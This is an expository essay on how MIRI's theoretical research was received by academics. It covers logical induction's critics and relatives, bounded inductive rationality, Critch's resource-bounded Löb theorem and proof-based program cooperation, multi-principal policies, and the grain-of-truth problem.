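The complexity theorist Scott Aaronson recommended the preprint on his blog in October 2016. In *Stuff That's Happened*, a round-up of news, Aaronson (2016) called it a "sophisticated paper" and hoped that mathematicians, logicians, economists and others would give it the attention it deserved. He gave it one paragraph and did not assess the proofs. Most of the 81 responses to the post were about other things, especially that year's US presidential election, but the physicist Matt Leifer argued that the preprint addressed "a pseudo problem".

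The usual Dutch book argument rules out bets that are certain to lose money. Leifer preferred a weaker rule, that a rational person never accepts bets they *believe* are certain to lose. Under this rule, a mathematician who does not know whether the Riemann hypothesis is a theorem can bet either way.

Leifer admitted that his rule would damage standard probability theory. For example, the probabilities of two mutually exclusive events would have to add only if the person believed that the events were exclusive. He thought this was realistic, since someone might assume that the next car round the corner cannot be both red and green, and then see a red car with green racing stripes. In his view, logical induction described one set of conditions under which a person should reason inductively about mathematics, but it was not irrational to reject those conditions.

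Benson-Tilsen answered that Hacking's 1967 proposal was much like Leifer's rule, and that Eells had found it too weak. Hacking's proposal faults people only for contradicting logical facts they already know, so it gives them no reason to discover new ones. The logical induction criterion is stricter because it also rules out reasoners whom an efficient bookmaker could exploit repeatedly. Benson-Tilsen conceded that the criterion did not seem "particularly Bayesian" and said that researchers were still looking for a philosophically cleaner way to understand it.

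Leifer's rule is enough to show that a mathematician can bet on an open conjecture without being irrational. But a program could follow the rule and never learn anything, so the rule does not help someone who wants to build a program that makes good guesses about long calculations. MIRI was interested in such programs, so Benson-Tilsen's reply seems right for MIRI's purposes. But the reply does not show that Leifer was wrong about what rationality requires of people.

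### Philosophers working on the same problem

*Logical ignorance and logical learning* (Pettigrew 2020) also starts from Hacking's idea. Under the Dutch book argument, a person is irrational if they would lose money in every possible world, so the result depends on which worlds count as possible. The standard version counts only worlds that obey the laws of logic, while Hacking and Pettigrew count every world that the person has not yet ruled out by observation, reasoning or any other means.

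A student who has just learned to test statements with truth tables is not irrational for doubting Peirce's law, ((p → q) → p) → p, before finishing its table. Although the law is a logical truth, the student hasn't yet ruled out worlds in which it is false. Completing each row should make the student more confident in it.

These worlds resemble the "plausible worlds" that Garrabrant and colleagues use to value a trader's holdings. The main difference is that Pettigrew allows worlds that break even the rules for "and", "or" and "not", if the person has not noticed the contradiction.

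Pettigrew also uses I. J. Good's theorem about the value of information to answer Eells's complaint that Hacking's rule gives nobody a reason to think. Under the theorem, a person should acquire information if its expected benefit to their decisions exceeds its cost. Suppose you win $10 for saying correctly whether a statement is a theorem, and you are 60% confident that it is. Guessing is worth $6 on average. Working out the answer first is worth $10, so you should do it if the effort costs you less than $4. A logic teacher who is unsure of a simple law may therefore be irrational when a beginner with the same doubts is not, because the teacher could check it with much less effort. An ideal reasoner who can think without effort should be logically omniscient.

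Skipper and Bjerring, in *Bayesianism for non-ideal agents*, agree with Eells that Hacking's rule demands too little. They criticize three prominent approaches to logical omniscience, by Hacking, Daniel Garber and Jaakko Hintikka, and do not count logical induction among them. They object that some versions of these approaches still require people to recognize extremely complicated logical truths, while others excuse people who miss the most obvious ones. They propose to model what a person can infer with limited mental resources. Pettigrew considered this compatible with his own theory, which covers how to adjust one's beliefs after learning a logical truth but not how people learn it.

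Elga and Rayo (2021), in *Fragmentation and logical omniscience*, explain why it is hard to require people to see obvious logical connections but excuse them for missing difficult ones. If A₁ obviously implies A₂, a sensible person should be at least as confident of A₂ as of A₁. If each statement in a chain obviously implies the next, that person should also be at least as confident of the last statement, Aₙ, as of A₁, even if the chain has hundreds of steps and nobody could see the connection at a glance.

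Elga and Rayo avoid this by giving each person several coherent sets of probabilities for use in different circumstances. For example, two people may both know how to spell "dreamt", yet only one thinks of it when a crossword asks for a word ending in "mt". The other has the information but cannot access it for that purpose. A person can become more consistent by turning their attention from one thing to the next.

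A logical inductor avoids the problem differently, because its criterion allows incoherent probabilities on any particular day. But the philosophers are asking what a person can reasonably believe now, which a guarantee about the distant future does not answer. This difference in aims may be one reason they did not make more use of MIRI's result.

It is not clear how much Pettigrew, Elga and Rayo knew about logical induction. Pettigrew's reference list has no paper by Garrabrant, and a footnote in Elga and Rayo lists ten works on probabilistic versions of the problem, none of them from MIRI. These omissions do not show that they rejected the work. Two web searches found no academic paper that discusses the logical induction criterion. One was for philosophy papers on the criterion, and the other was for work at the University of California, Irvine, which has a department of logic and philosophy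 of science. The searches did not cover logic journals or seminar talks, so they may have missed some responses.

### Defensive forecasting

One early commenter thought MIRI should have mentioned defensive forecasting as a precursor of logical induction. Vladimir Vovk, Akimichi Takemura and Glenn Shafer introduced defensive forecasting in the mid-2000s, in research that treats probability as a betting game.

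In the simplest version, a forecaster announces a probability p each day that it will rain. A sceptic then buys S(p) tickets at a price of p, each of which pays $1 if it rains. A negative S(p) means that the sceptic sells. The forecaster knows the function S in advance, and S must be continuous. There are three cases:

- If S(p) = 0 for some p, the forecaster announces that p and the sceptic does not bet.
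- If S(p) is always positive, the forecaster announces 1. The sceptic pays $1 for tickets that can never be worth more.
- If S(p) is always negative, the forecaster announces 0. The sceptic gives tickets away.

The sceptic never makes a profit, whatever the weather. This is useful because one can design a sceptic who would get rich if the forecasts were unreliable. For example, if it has rained on 80% of the days with forecasts near 60%, the sceptic buys tickets at prices near 60 cents. To prevent this sceptic from getting rich, the forecaster must give forecasts that match the frequency of rain in the long run.

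The logical induction algorithm handles its combined trader in much the same way. The two methods are nearly identical when there is only one sentence to price.

But mathematical statements are harder to forecast than rain. The algorithm has to price many logically related sentences at once, so Garrabrant and colleagues use Brouwer's fixed-point theorem instead of finding a point where a single continuous function equals zero. A theorem prover may also take an extremely long time to settle a sentence, or never settle it, whereas the forecaster learns each evening whether it rained. The preprint therefore needs plausible worlds to value unsettled bets, and budgets to limit what each trader can lose.

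The commenter's point about credit was reasonable, since the central trick was about a decade old. The preprint's main contribution was to apply it to logic and work out the consequences. Referees in learning theory could have pointed out the connection, just as one of Open Philanthropy's reviewers pointed out literature that MIRI had missed in its paper on delayed feedback.

### A theory of bounded choice

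Logical induction produces probabilities but does not specify how an agent should use them. Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer (2023), in *A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality*, proposed a similar criterion for choices. They published it at TARK, the conference that had accepted the short paper on logical induction six years earlier.

Oesterheld and colleagues say that using a logical inductor's probabilities to choose the option with the highest expected payoff does not work, because it is hard to reason about actions the agent does not take. Garrabrant had pointed out this difficulty in a 2017 forum post. A logical inductor learns from results, and an option that the agent never chooses produces none. An agent that wrongly expects a bad outcome from an option could therefore avoid it forever. Choosing at random now and then would help, but Oesterheld and colleagues do not think a rational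 agent should have to do so.

They illustrate a related problem with a choice between two options. The first pays 1/2. The second pays 1 if the agent's program chooses the first option in this situation, and 0 otherwise. Suppose the agent is logically omniscient and always takes the better option. If it knows that it will choose the first, the second is worth 1, so it should choose the second. If it knows that it will choose the second, the second is worth nothing, so it should choose the first. Both cases lead to a contradiction, so no such agent can exist.

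#### The criterion

In each round, the agent chooses from a finite set of options and receives a reward between 0 and 1. The theory does not define the rewards that the other options would have given. The agent also estimates its reward in advance and considers a list of hypotheses, each of which recommends an option and promises a reward.

Let eₜ be the agent's estimate in round t, rₜ its reward, and hₜ the reward that a hypothesis promises. The agent is a boundedly rational inductive agent, or BRIA, if it meets two conditions:

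1. **No overestimation.** The average of eₜ − rₜ over the first T rounds eventually stays below any positive number, however small.
2. **Coverage.** If a hypothesis promises more than the agent's own estimate in infinitely many rounds, the agent must have tested it by choosing the options it recommends. The sum of rₜ − hₜ over the tests must fall without limit, as measured in the rounds where the agent turns the hypothesis down.

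In other words, an agent can keep ignoring an attractive promise only if it has found that the hypothesis does not keep its promises.

Suppose that in round t the agent can take either a sure payment xₜ or the value of the 2^t-th binary digit of π. One hypothesis always recommends the sure payment and promises exactly xₜ. The payment always matches the promise, so from some round onwards the agent's estimate must be at least xₜ. Another hypothesis recommends the digit and promises 0.49. If the agent cannot predict the digits, its tests of this hypothesis will pay 0.5 on average, which is more than promised, so its estimate must eventually be at least 0.49 too. The same argument works for any promise below 0.5.

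The agent's estimate therefore approaches at least the larger of xₜ and 1/2. Because the agent cannot overestimate, it must earn that much on average. To do so, it must take the sure payment when that payment is above 1/2 and the digit when the payment is below 1/2, in all but a vanishing fraction of rounds. If the sure payment alternated between 0.3 and 0.6, the agent would learn to earn 0.55 per round on average.

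The paradoxical offer has a similar solution. The hypothesis "choose the first option and expect 1/2" always predicts the reward correctly, so the agent must eventually earn 1/2 on average. The second option yields nothing whenever the agent takes it, so the agent learns to take the first almost every time.

#### From a market to an auction

One way to build a BRIA is to hold an auction among the hypotheses each round. Every hypothesis bids the reward it promises, but no more than its current wealth. The agent follows the highest bidder, which pays its bid and keeps the reward. A hypothesis that promises 0.9 and earns 0.5 loses 0.4 each time it wins, and soon has too little wealth to bid so much. Each hypothesis also gets a small allowance that grows without limit over time, so the agent never stops giving it chances. The total allowance per round shrinks towards zero, which keeps the agent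 from overestimating in the long run.

| | Logical inductor | BRIA |
|---|---|---|
| Output | Probabilities for sentences | A choice and an estimate of its reward |
| Competitors | Traders | Hypotheses |
| Evidence | Theorems, as a prover finds them | Rewards from the options chosen |
| Method | Search for prices that leave no profit | Auction among the hypotheses |
| Consistency among beliefs | Guaranteed in the limit | Not guaranteed |

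The auction takes much less computing power than the search for prices. If the hypotheses run in time proportional to g(t), the agent needs only g(t) multiplied by a factor that can grow as slowly as the designer likes. Oesterheld and colleagues also prove that, under mild conditions, no agent can meet the criterion for all such hypotheses in time proportional to g(t) itself, so the auction is almost as fast as possible. But the theory does not guarantee that an agent's beliefs will fit together logically, and Oesterheld and colleagues leave open whether a modified criterion could guarantee this.

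#### The folk theorem

In game theory, a "folk theorem" is a result showing that a game can have almost any outcome in which each player does better than it could guarantee on its own. Oesterheld and colleagues prove one for BRIAs in two-player games. There are two BRIAs whose long-run behaviour comes arbitrarily close to any given pattern of play, provided the pattern gives each player more, on average, than it could secure by sticking to one action while the other player did its worst. Conversely, if a BRIA's hypotheses include the simplest fixed strategies, its average reward will in the limit be at least the amount it could have secured this way.

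In one prisoner's dilemma, each player gets 0.7 if both cooperate and 0.3 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 1 and the other gets nothing. A player can guarantee 0.3 by defecting. Mutual cooperation gives each player more than that, so two BRIAs can learn to cooperate almost all the time. Standard learning methods, such as those that aim for low regret, always end in defection in this game.

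For cooperation to last, each agent needs a reason to reject the hypothesis "defect and expect 1". It has that reason if the other player also defects in the rounds when the agent tests the hypothesis, because each test then yields a reward of only 0.3. Retaliation in later rounds doesn't deter the agent, since a BRIA tries to maximize only its current reward.

The theorem shows that cooperation is possible, but not that it is likely. Another pair of BRIAs could meet the same criterion and settle close to mutual defection. The theory therefore rules out very little in such games, and a designer who wanted cooperation would need something beyond the criterion to bring it about.

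"A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality" is the clearest case of academics using logical induction in new theorems. Caspar Oesterheld and Vincent Conitzer, who worked in a university computer science department, wrote it with Abram Demski, and they say that earlier work on logical induction partly inspired theirs. Demski was at MIRI, so the response did not come entirely from outside. The collaboration gave him university colleagues and a refereed publication without a university post. An arXiv search for papers that use the logical induction criterion returned only two, both MIRI's own, and missed this one, so there may be others.

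#### Guarantees without deadlines

Stuart Russell and his colleagues had taken a different approach to limited reasoners in the 1990s, before Russell founded CHAI. Roughly, they called a program boundedly optimal if it was the best program within a given bound on computation. Oesterheld and colleagues point out that such a program is generally hard to design. Their own agents are easier to construct but are guaranteed to behave sensibly only in the limit. As with logical induction, the theorems don't show how good an agent's choices will be after a thousand rounds.

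Critch, who co-wrote the original preprint, raised a similar concern about logical induction in a 2020 report with the machine learning researcher David Krueger. They observed that the theory gives no upper bounds on what bounded reasoners can do and no estimates of how much computation those reasoners need. Someone assessing the safety of a particular machine would want both, for example to judge whether it could predict its overseers' behavior.

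## Andrew Critch's papers before and after joining CHAI

Critch is the only one of the nine MIRI theorists whose record shows a later university job, so his papers can be compared before and after the move. A single case can show what kind of work was possible in each place, but not what he would have written if he had stayed at MIRI. His version of Löb's theorem for proofs of limited length is the most useful result for the comparison because he worked on it in both places. He posted it as a preprint in 2016, published it in a logic journal in 2019, and built on it with two CHAI colleagues in 2022.

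### Programs that cooperate when they find a proof

In one version of the prisoner's dilemma, each player gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the other gets nothing. The players meet once, and each is a program that can read the other's code before it chooses. In 2004 the computer scientist Moshe Tennenholtz described a program that cooperates if the other's code is identical to its own and defects otherwise. Two copies cooperate, and neither programmer would gain by entering a different program. But if one copy contains an extra comment, the code no longer matches and both programs defect.

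MIRI's researchers looked for a less fragile rule. *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Barasz et al., 2014) studied "modal agents", which base their choices on what they can prove about each other. One modal agent, FairBot, cooperates if it can prove that its opponent will cooperate, and otherwise defects. If its proofs are reliable, it never cooperates with a program that defects against it.

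Löb's theorem, which prevents a program from certifying its successor, also implies that FairBot cooperates with a copy of itself, even though each seems to be waiting for the other to go first. Let P be the statement "FairBot cooperates with its copy". If P is provable, FairBot will find the proof and cooperate, which makes P true. The formal system can therefore prove "if P is provable, then P" from FairBot's code. By Löb's theorem, it also proves P, so both programs find the proof and cooperate.

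But nobody could build this version of FairBot. In *The Problem of IndignationBot, Part 3*, a post on his blog, Critch pointed out that no program can decide whether an arbitrary statement has a proof. A real program has to stop searching at some point. According to MIRI, some readers objected to the assumption of unlimited resources and worried that the results would not all carry over to finite computations. The worry was reasonable because Löb's theorem in its usual form places no limit on the length of a proof.

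### A theorem for limited proofs

*Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (Critch, 2016) studies a limited version of FairBot, which checks every possible proof of up to k characters and defects if none shows that its opponent will cooperate. Most people wrongly expect two copies to defect, because a proof about the first seems to need a proof about the second, which needs another proof about the first, until the search runs out. Critch, who had got it wrong himself, asked dozens of mathematicians and computer scientists, and none of them at first reached the right answer by a valid argument.

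The theorem concerns a statement p(k) about a number k, and a limit f(k) that grows faster than any multiple of log k. Suppose a formal system proves, for every k:

"If p(k) has a proof of at most f(k) characters, then p(k)."

Then the system proves p(k) for every k above some threshold. This growth condition is enough for systems that can internally verify a proof in space proportional to its length. Critch's general version also covers systems that need more space.

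For two copies of FairBot, p(k) is "FairBot with limit k cooperates with its copy" and f(k) is k. FairBot is written to cooperate if it finds a proof of p(k) within the limit, so the condition holds. The two copies therefore cooperate whenever k is large enough.

Critch's proof follows the usual proof of Löb's theorem but also counts the characters. It uses a self-referential sentence ψ(k): "If this sentence has a proof of at most g(k) characters, then p(k)." The function g grows faster than log k but more slowly than f.

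1. Suppose ψ(k) has a proof of at most g(k) characters. The system can verify that proof, and so prove that it exists. Combining this with ψ(k) gives a proof of p(k), which for large k is shorter than f(k) characters. By the theorem's assumption, p(k) is then true.
2. Step 1 establishes that if ψ(k) has a proof of at most g(k) characters, then p(k). But that is ψ(k) itself. The system has therefore proved ψ(k) for all large k at once, in a single proof of fixed length.
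3. To prove ψ(k) for one particular k, the system adds a line containing that number. Writing k in binary takes about log₂ k characters, so for large k the whole proof fits within g(k).
4. Since ψ(k) has a proof of the required length, p(k) follows.

The threshold is needed because the fixed-length argument has to fit within the limit. Writing down the limit takes little space, since one billion is only 30 digits long in binary. The proof avoids an endless regress because ψ(k) refers to itself without having to contain a copy of its own proof.

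One reader, Stevens (2016), doubted in *Parametric Bounded Version of Löb's Theorem* that any computer could reach the threshold. Stevens noted that the axioms of arithmetic also hold in structures with "non-standard" numbers, which are larger than every ordinary number. If the threshold were one of those, the theorem would not apply to any limit a programmer could choose.

The objection seems mistaken. In Critch's statement, the threshold is an ordinary number, and for every ordinary k above it the system proves that FairBot cooperates with its copy. If the system proves only true statements about ordinary numbers, the two programs will cooperate when run. FairBot can cooperate only after finding a proof of at most k characters, so a proof of ordinary length must exist. But Stevens's note was a personal commentary outside any refereeing process, and no editor had to make sure Critch answered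 it.

### Two different programs

Critch extended the result to programs that are not copies of each other. He called a program "G-fair" if it provably cooperates whenever there is a short enough proof that its opponent will cooperate with it. The length limit is k + G(ℓ), where ℓ is the length of the opponent's code and G is an increasing function, so there is room for proofs about long programs. FairBot with this limit is G-fair, and so are many other programs, in any programming language.

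Take two families of G-fair programs, Aₘ and Bₙ, with limits m and n. Let p(k) be the statement "Aₘ and Bₙ cooperate with each other whenever m and n are both greater than k". Suppose p(k) has a short proof. Filling in particular values of m and n gives a slightly longer proof that this pair will cooperate. Both programs' limits are large enough to include that proof, so by fairness both cooperate. The same reasoning covers every pair with limits above k, so p(k) is true.

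The bounded theorem applies to self-fulfilling statements of this kind. If G grows fast enough, the system proves p(k) for all large k, and any two such programs with large enough limits cooperate, even without repeated games, reputations or identical code. Each gets 2 instead of the 1 it would get from mutual defection.

Critch did this work at MIRI. He posted the first version of the preprint in February 2016 and had revised it twice by the end of March. He announced the proof on his blog, in *The Problem of IndignationBot, Part 4*, and said he suspected that the same behaviour could appear in reasoning systems outside formal logic.

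Critch thanked three MIRI colleagues, LaVictoire, Taylor and Eisenstat, and the mathematician Jacob Tsimerman for conversations that helped him check his ideas. He said Paul Christiano's belief that such a result should exist strongly influenced his decision to look for one. Although Critch had no university post, he had informed colleagues to consult and a grant for the research from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with risks from technology.

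### From the preprint to the journal

Critch's *A Parametric, Resource-Bounded Generalization of Löb's Theorem* appeared online in the *Journal of Symbolic Logic* in April 2019. It lists only MIRI as his affiliation, although by his own account he had been at CHAI since 2017. The journal's identifier for the paper is numbered 2017, which suggests that he had submitted it by then. His best-documented journal publication in logic during the CHAI years is therefore MIRI work that appeared late.

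The theorem changed much less than its presentation between the preprint and the journal article. Critch's later paper at CHAI uses a version that closely matches the preprint's and describes it as a special case of the journal's. But in the preprint's abstract, Critch promised "powerful implications" for game theory. The journal abstract describes two theorems and mentions software that checks proofs.

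Critch cut the reference list from 18 items to 11. He removed ten, including Thomas Schelling's writings on strategy and nuclear deterrence, an open letter on research priorities for AI, and a MIRI paper on decision theory. He added three, all closer to the journal's subject: George Boolos's book on the logic of provability, an earlier paper by Pavel Pudlák on the lengths of proofs, and a book on Metamath, a computer language for mathematics.

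The preprint also has a section criticizing causal decision theory, which evaluates an action by its effects. FairBot cooperates only with programs that will cooperate with it, so no opponent can defect against it and collect 3. But if two FairBots in separate rooms print their answers at the same moment, neither printout can affect the other, so a causal theorist might wrongly think that one FairBot would do better to print "defect".

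The article cites none of the three works that this section of the preprint relied on, so Critch probably cut the section or greatly shortened it. Its argument was part of MIRI's wider research on decisions by predictable agents. The loss of the argument resembles what Soares described in 2018, when he complained that his own academic papers explained poorly what had puzzled him. But a logician could check the theorem without the argument, which Critch had already made public in the preprint.

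The bounded theorem also suited a journal better than logical induction did, because its proof takes only a few pages and a referee could check all of it. "Logical Induction" runs to more than a hundred pages, and no journal version appears to exist. Both papers came from MIRI, so affiliation cannot explain the difference.

### An earlier reply from a mathematician

MIRI's research on Löb's theorem had reached academic mathematics before Critch joined the institute. In 2013 Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff asked whether a formal system could avoid the Löbian obstacle. The mathematician Nik Weaver took up their question in a preprint that December.

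Weaver (2013), in *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness*, considered a machine M that may take an action only after proving a statement A₀. Even if a second machine already has a proof, M cannot conclude that A₀ is true, because M cannot prove that proofs of this kind are always reliable. M has to obtain the proof and check it line by line. The proof might be astronomically long, even if a short argument shows that someone could construct it.

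Weaver thought that changing the rules for acting would easily handle this problem. For example, a designer could let M act once it has proved that a proof of A₀ exists. His more general approach added a new predicate to arithmetic, meaning roughly that a statement is "assertible". According to Weaver, such a system "effectively verifies its own soundness" if what it proves about arithmetic is true.

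Löb's theorem still applies to Weaver's system, so the system can affirm its own reliability only in a different sense. A designer would then have to decide whether an assertible statement is good enough to act on. MIRI's original question was partly about that decision, so logic alone cannot settle whether Weaver answered it.

Weaver's reply shows that a preprint on an unusual problem could draw a technical response from a mathematician within months. But neither Critch's 2016 preprint nor his 2019 article cites Weaver, perhaps because Weaver did not deal with limits on the length of proofs.

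### A machine with several masters

Critch's first paper with Stuart Russell, *Servant of Many Masters* (2017), is about a machine that makes a series of decisions for people with different goals and beliefs. The machine's policy is its plan for what to do after every possible observation. A policy is "Pareto-optimal" if no other policy would be better for one person without being worse for another, when each judges by their own beliefs.

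Suppose that the machine serves Ann and Bob. If it can choose at random between policies, every efficient policy maximizes a weighted sum of their expected utilities,

w_A E_A[U_A] + w_B E_B[U_B],

for some weights w_A and w_B. Ann's expectation uses her probabilities and Bob's uses his. Now suppose that the machine makes an observation o before it acts. The part of the sum that depends on what it does after o is

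w_A P_A(o) E_A[U_A | o] + w_B P_B(o) E_B[U_B | o].

The machine can plan separately for each observation, so an efficient policy maximizes this expression for every o. After seeing o, the machine therefore acts as if Ann's weight were w_A P_A(o) and Bob's were w_B P_B(o). Each person's weight is multiplied by the probability they gave to o, so whoever gave it the higher probability gains influence relative to the other.

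Suppose Ann and Bob start with equal weights. Ann thinks the chance of rain is 0.9 and Bob thinks it is 0.3. If it rains, their weights become 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45 and 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.15, or 75% and 25% when rescaled to add up to 1. If it stays dry, the weights become 0.05 and 0.35, or 12.5% and 87.5%. After two rainy days with the same forecasts, Ann would have 90% of the weight.

Both have reason to agree to this in advance. Suppose the machine has one prize, which each values at 1. If it tosses a fair coin for the prize, each expects 0.5. If it gives the prize to Ann when it rains and to Bob when it is dry, Ann expects 0.9 and Bob expects 0.7. They are in effect betting on the weather, and each thinks the bet is favourable.

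If Ann and Bob had the same beliefs, both weights would change by the same factor, so their ratio would stay fixed. The economist John Harsanyi used fixed weights in his work on combining people's interests, which *Servant of Many Masters* cites. The paper's new result is that fixed weights can be inefficient when people disagree about the facts.

The rule is about efficiency, though, and an efficient arrangement can be unfair. Bob's needs are no less important because he misjudged the weather. He would also want to renegotiate once it had rained, so the arrangement works only if he cannot withdraw. If he had given rain no chance, his weight would have fallen to zero and stayed there, however good his later forecasts were.

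Critch had started on this subject before the joint paper. *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning* (2017), a January preprint with almost the same subtitle, cites his work on Löb's theorem, the logical induction preprint, and research by Russell and others on machines that learn what people want. By November, the references no longer included the two MIRI preprints or a paper on competition to develop AI, but they still included *Superintelligence*, Nick Bostrom's book about the risks of advanced AI. The references in the journal article on Löb's theorem had changed in much the same way.

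### Proof-based cooperation at CHAI

Critch later returned to programs that reason about each other. In *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs* (2022), Critch, Dennis and Russell renamed FairBot "DUPOC", for "defect unless proof of cooperation". They compared it with "CUPOD", which cooperates unless it finds a proof that its opponent will defect.

For large limits, two copies of CUPOD defect, even though CUPOD looks friendlier than DUPOC. If there were a short proof that they defect, both would find it and defect, so by the bounded theorem such a proof exists. Two copies of DUPOC cooperate for the same reason. Across several presentations to about 100 graduate students and faculty in computer science, roughly 95% guessed that the search for a proof of cooperation would fail.

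Critch and colleagues also considered programs that test conditional statements. CIMCIC cooperates if it can prove that its own cooperation implies its opponent's. DIMCID defects if it can prove that its own cooperation implies its opponent's defection.

| Programs, with large limits | Outcome |
|---|---|
| DUPOC and DUPOC | Both cooperate |
| CUPOD and CUPOD | Both defect |
| CIMCIC and CIMCIC | Both cooperate |
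| DUPOC and CIMCIC | Both cooperate |
| DIMCID and DIMCID | Both defect |
| CUPOD and DIMCID | Both defect |
| DUPOC and CUPOD | Unproved; Critch and colleagues expect only DUPOC to defect |
| CUPOD and CIMCIC | Unknown |
| DUPOC and DIMCID | Unknown |

The last three pairs are among the paper's ten open problems. They are difficult because no outcome is obviously self-fulfilling. One program's search may fail while the other's succeeds, and the bounded theorem does not help to show that a search will fail. Another open problem is to find limited versions of all the modal agents that MIRI's researchers studied. Barasz and colleagues added a note to their preprint in 2021 that such versions of their results "have yet to be proved". Critch's theorem therefore answered the original objection for FairBot and similar programs, but not for the whole theory.

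In the 2022 paper, Critch and colleagues also respond to the complaint that trying every possible proof takes far too long. Even with an alphabet of two symbols, there are about 10^30 strings of 100 characters. They point out that the theorem does not depend on the order of the search, so if both programs try the right proof first, they can cooperate in a fraction of a second. But someone has to supply that proof in advance. Another of the open problems was whether two independently designed programs could find it on an ordinary computer.

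The result also holds when the programs are uncertain about each other's choices. Suppose each program cooperates with probability q if it can prove that the other will cooperate with at least that probability. For large limits, both cooperate with probability at least 2q − 1, which is 0.9 when q is 0.95. But the programs still need to prove statements about probabilities, so the theorem does not cover a system that has only learned from experience to predict its opponent.

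The largest change since 2016 is that Critch and colleagues use the programs to represent human institutions that can inspect each other's rules and culture. They imagine two organizations, each prepared to cooperate once it knows that the other will. A signed document predicting their cooperation could then lead them to cooperate, with no contract to enforce it. The paper connects this with research on self-fulfilling prophecies in schools, politics and currency markets.

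Organizations follow their rules less exactly than programs follow their code, so the comparison is only suggestive. The usual proof also depends on an artificial self-referential sentence, which has no obvious counterpart in a negotiation. Critch and colleagues conjecture that a more natural proof exists and list finding one as their first open problem.

Critch and colleagues report in a footnote that several earlier reviewers thought such results applied only to programs in a specially designed language. The abstract and introduction of the published preprint stress that the results hold for any programming language. This emphasis makes the paper's scope clearer and may be a response to those reviewers.

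But the preprint still contains slips that a careful referee would probably have caught. For example, its version of the bounded theorem requires f(k) to exceed only some multiple of log k, but the proof in the 2016 preprint works only if f(k) outgrows every multiple of log k. The mistake doesn't affect the examples, because f(k) in them is k or about half of k, which grows fast enough.

### Why his questions changed

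Critch lists his interests at MIRI as bounded computational reasoning and open-source game theory, the study of programs that can read each other's code. For CHAI, he again lists open-source game theory and adds joint ownership of AI systems, interaction between people and AI, and risks to society as a whole.

His 2020 report with David Krueger, *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety*, combines these interests in a research agenda. Critch and Krueger call an AI system "prepotent" if it could transform the Earth at least as much as humans have and humans could not effectively stop or reverse the changes. A system could be prepotent without having general intelligence. The Future of Life Institute's interview about the report, *Andrew Critch on AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety*, covers both the problem of serving several stakeholders and ways humanity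 might fail to survive prepotent AI.

The agenda emphasizes cases with many people and many AI systems. People want different things, so it is unclear what it would mean for all these systems to be aligned with them. Whether humanity survives is a more definite question. *Servant of Many Masters* deals with one machine and several people, and the papers on program cooperation deal with several machines. MIRI's 2014 agenda had focused on how a single idealized agent should reason, although it also covered how such an agent should act when others could predict it.

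Critch says he works on extreme risks because they are neglected. He writes that he produced the report with Krueger because many researchers are relatively shy about discussing these risks. He might return to thinking about AI's benefits if the subject began to receive enough attention. His reasoning is similar to MIRI's old preference for "uncrowded" problems, and he does not attribute his choice to work on these risks to CHAI.

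Critch gave a similar reason for continuing with game theory in *osgt is weird*, a blog post written about a year after the bounded theorem. He wrote that the subject needed much more research before people built many programs that could read and write code. The 2016 preprint had already made much the same case, so his reasons for studying program cooperation seem to have changed very little.

The 2017 papers on serving several people are harder to explain. The January preprint shows that Critch was interested in the subject by the start of 2017, the year he gives for his CHAI post. But he had already helped to launch the centre in 2016, so he could have either brought the idea with him or developed it through conversations at Berkeley.

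Russell may have had more influence on how Critch presented the work. Critch wrote the Löb preprint alone, while Russell co-wrote both *Servant of Many Masters* and the 2022 paper. A senior computer scientist could help connect an unusual problem with established research. However, Critch had already used reinforcement learning terms in the title of the January preprint, and he removed many MIRI-related references from the Löb article while listing MIRI as his affiliation. Writing for specialists probably explains some of the change, regardless of where he worked.

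The assumptions did not become consistently more practical. *Servant of Many Masters* assumes a machine that can find an efficient policy however hard the calculation is, and DUPOC searches through the same impossibly long list of proofs as the limited FairBot. These papers show little sign that a university department pushes theorists towards methods that engineers can use.

Critch worked full-time at CHAI until 2021, so part-time work cannot explain his new topics in 2017. It could explain a smaller output after 2021. His paper with Dennis and Russell appeared in August 2022, when he was part-time. But reviewers had already seen earlier drafts, so he and his colleagues may have done much of the work while he was still full-time.

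## Reflective oracles and infra-Bayesianism: from forum posts to learning theory papers

Other MIRI theorists reached academic readers without joining CHAI. Benya Fallenstein and Jessica Taylor wrote with co-authors at UC Berkeley and the Australian National University about reflective oracles, idealized devices that help programs predict each other. Vanessa Kosoy and Alexander Appel presented infra-Bayesianism, a theory of learning, in a sequence of posts on the Alignment Forum. Kosoy later developed related ideas in a master's thesis at the Hebrew University of Jerusalem.

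Both projects respond to a weakness of Bayesian learning. A Bayesian learner starts with a probability for each of several hypotheses and updates those probabilities as evidence comes in. The usual guarantees hold only if the learner gives the truth some probability at the start, which is hard to arrange when the world contains other learners or is more complicated than any hypothesis the learner can consider.

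### The grain-of-truth problem

In 1993 Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer studied repeated games in which each player has beliefs about the others' strategies, updates them after every round and makes the choice that looks best. Kalai and Lehrer proved that such players eventually behave almost as they would in a Nash equilibrium, where nobody can gain by changing strategy alone. The theorem requires each player to start with a "grain of truth", meaning that they give the others' actual strategies some probability, however small.

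Suppose Ann gives Bob's true strategy a probability of 1 in 1,000. She then gives any series of moves by Bob, however long, at least a thousandth of the probability that his true strategy gives it. If her predictions stayed poor, the ratio of her probability to the true one would fall towards zero, so her predictions must improve.

It is hard to find a set of strategies that also contains the players' best replies. Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein (2016), in *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem*, illustrate this with a repeated prisoner's dilemma. Each strategy cooperates until a certain round, or until the other player defects, and then defects forever. The best reply to any mixture of these strategies is another of the same kind, so two players who expect only such strategies have a grain of truth. But if they also consider tit for tat, which copies the opponent's last move, the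 best reply is no longer in the set. A Bayesian player usually has to be more powerful than whatever it predicts, and two players cannot each be more powerful than the other.

Researchers had found only small sets that worked, and game theorists had proved that several natural requirements on such a set cannot all hold at once. The computer scientist Marcus Hutter included the problem in a 2009 list of open questions.

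### An oracle that can answer at random

In MIRI's *Reflective Oracles*, Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano (2015) objected that game theory treats players as separate from the rest of the world, although real players are physical objects within it. They wanted an agent that could treat other agents as part of its environment. Such an agent cannot always predict another agent by running its program, because if both do this, neither program ever finishes.

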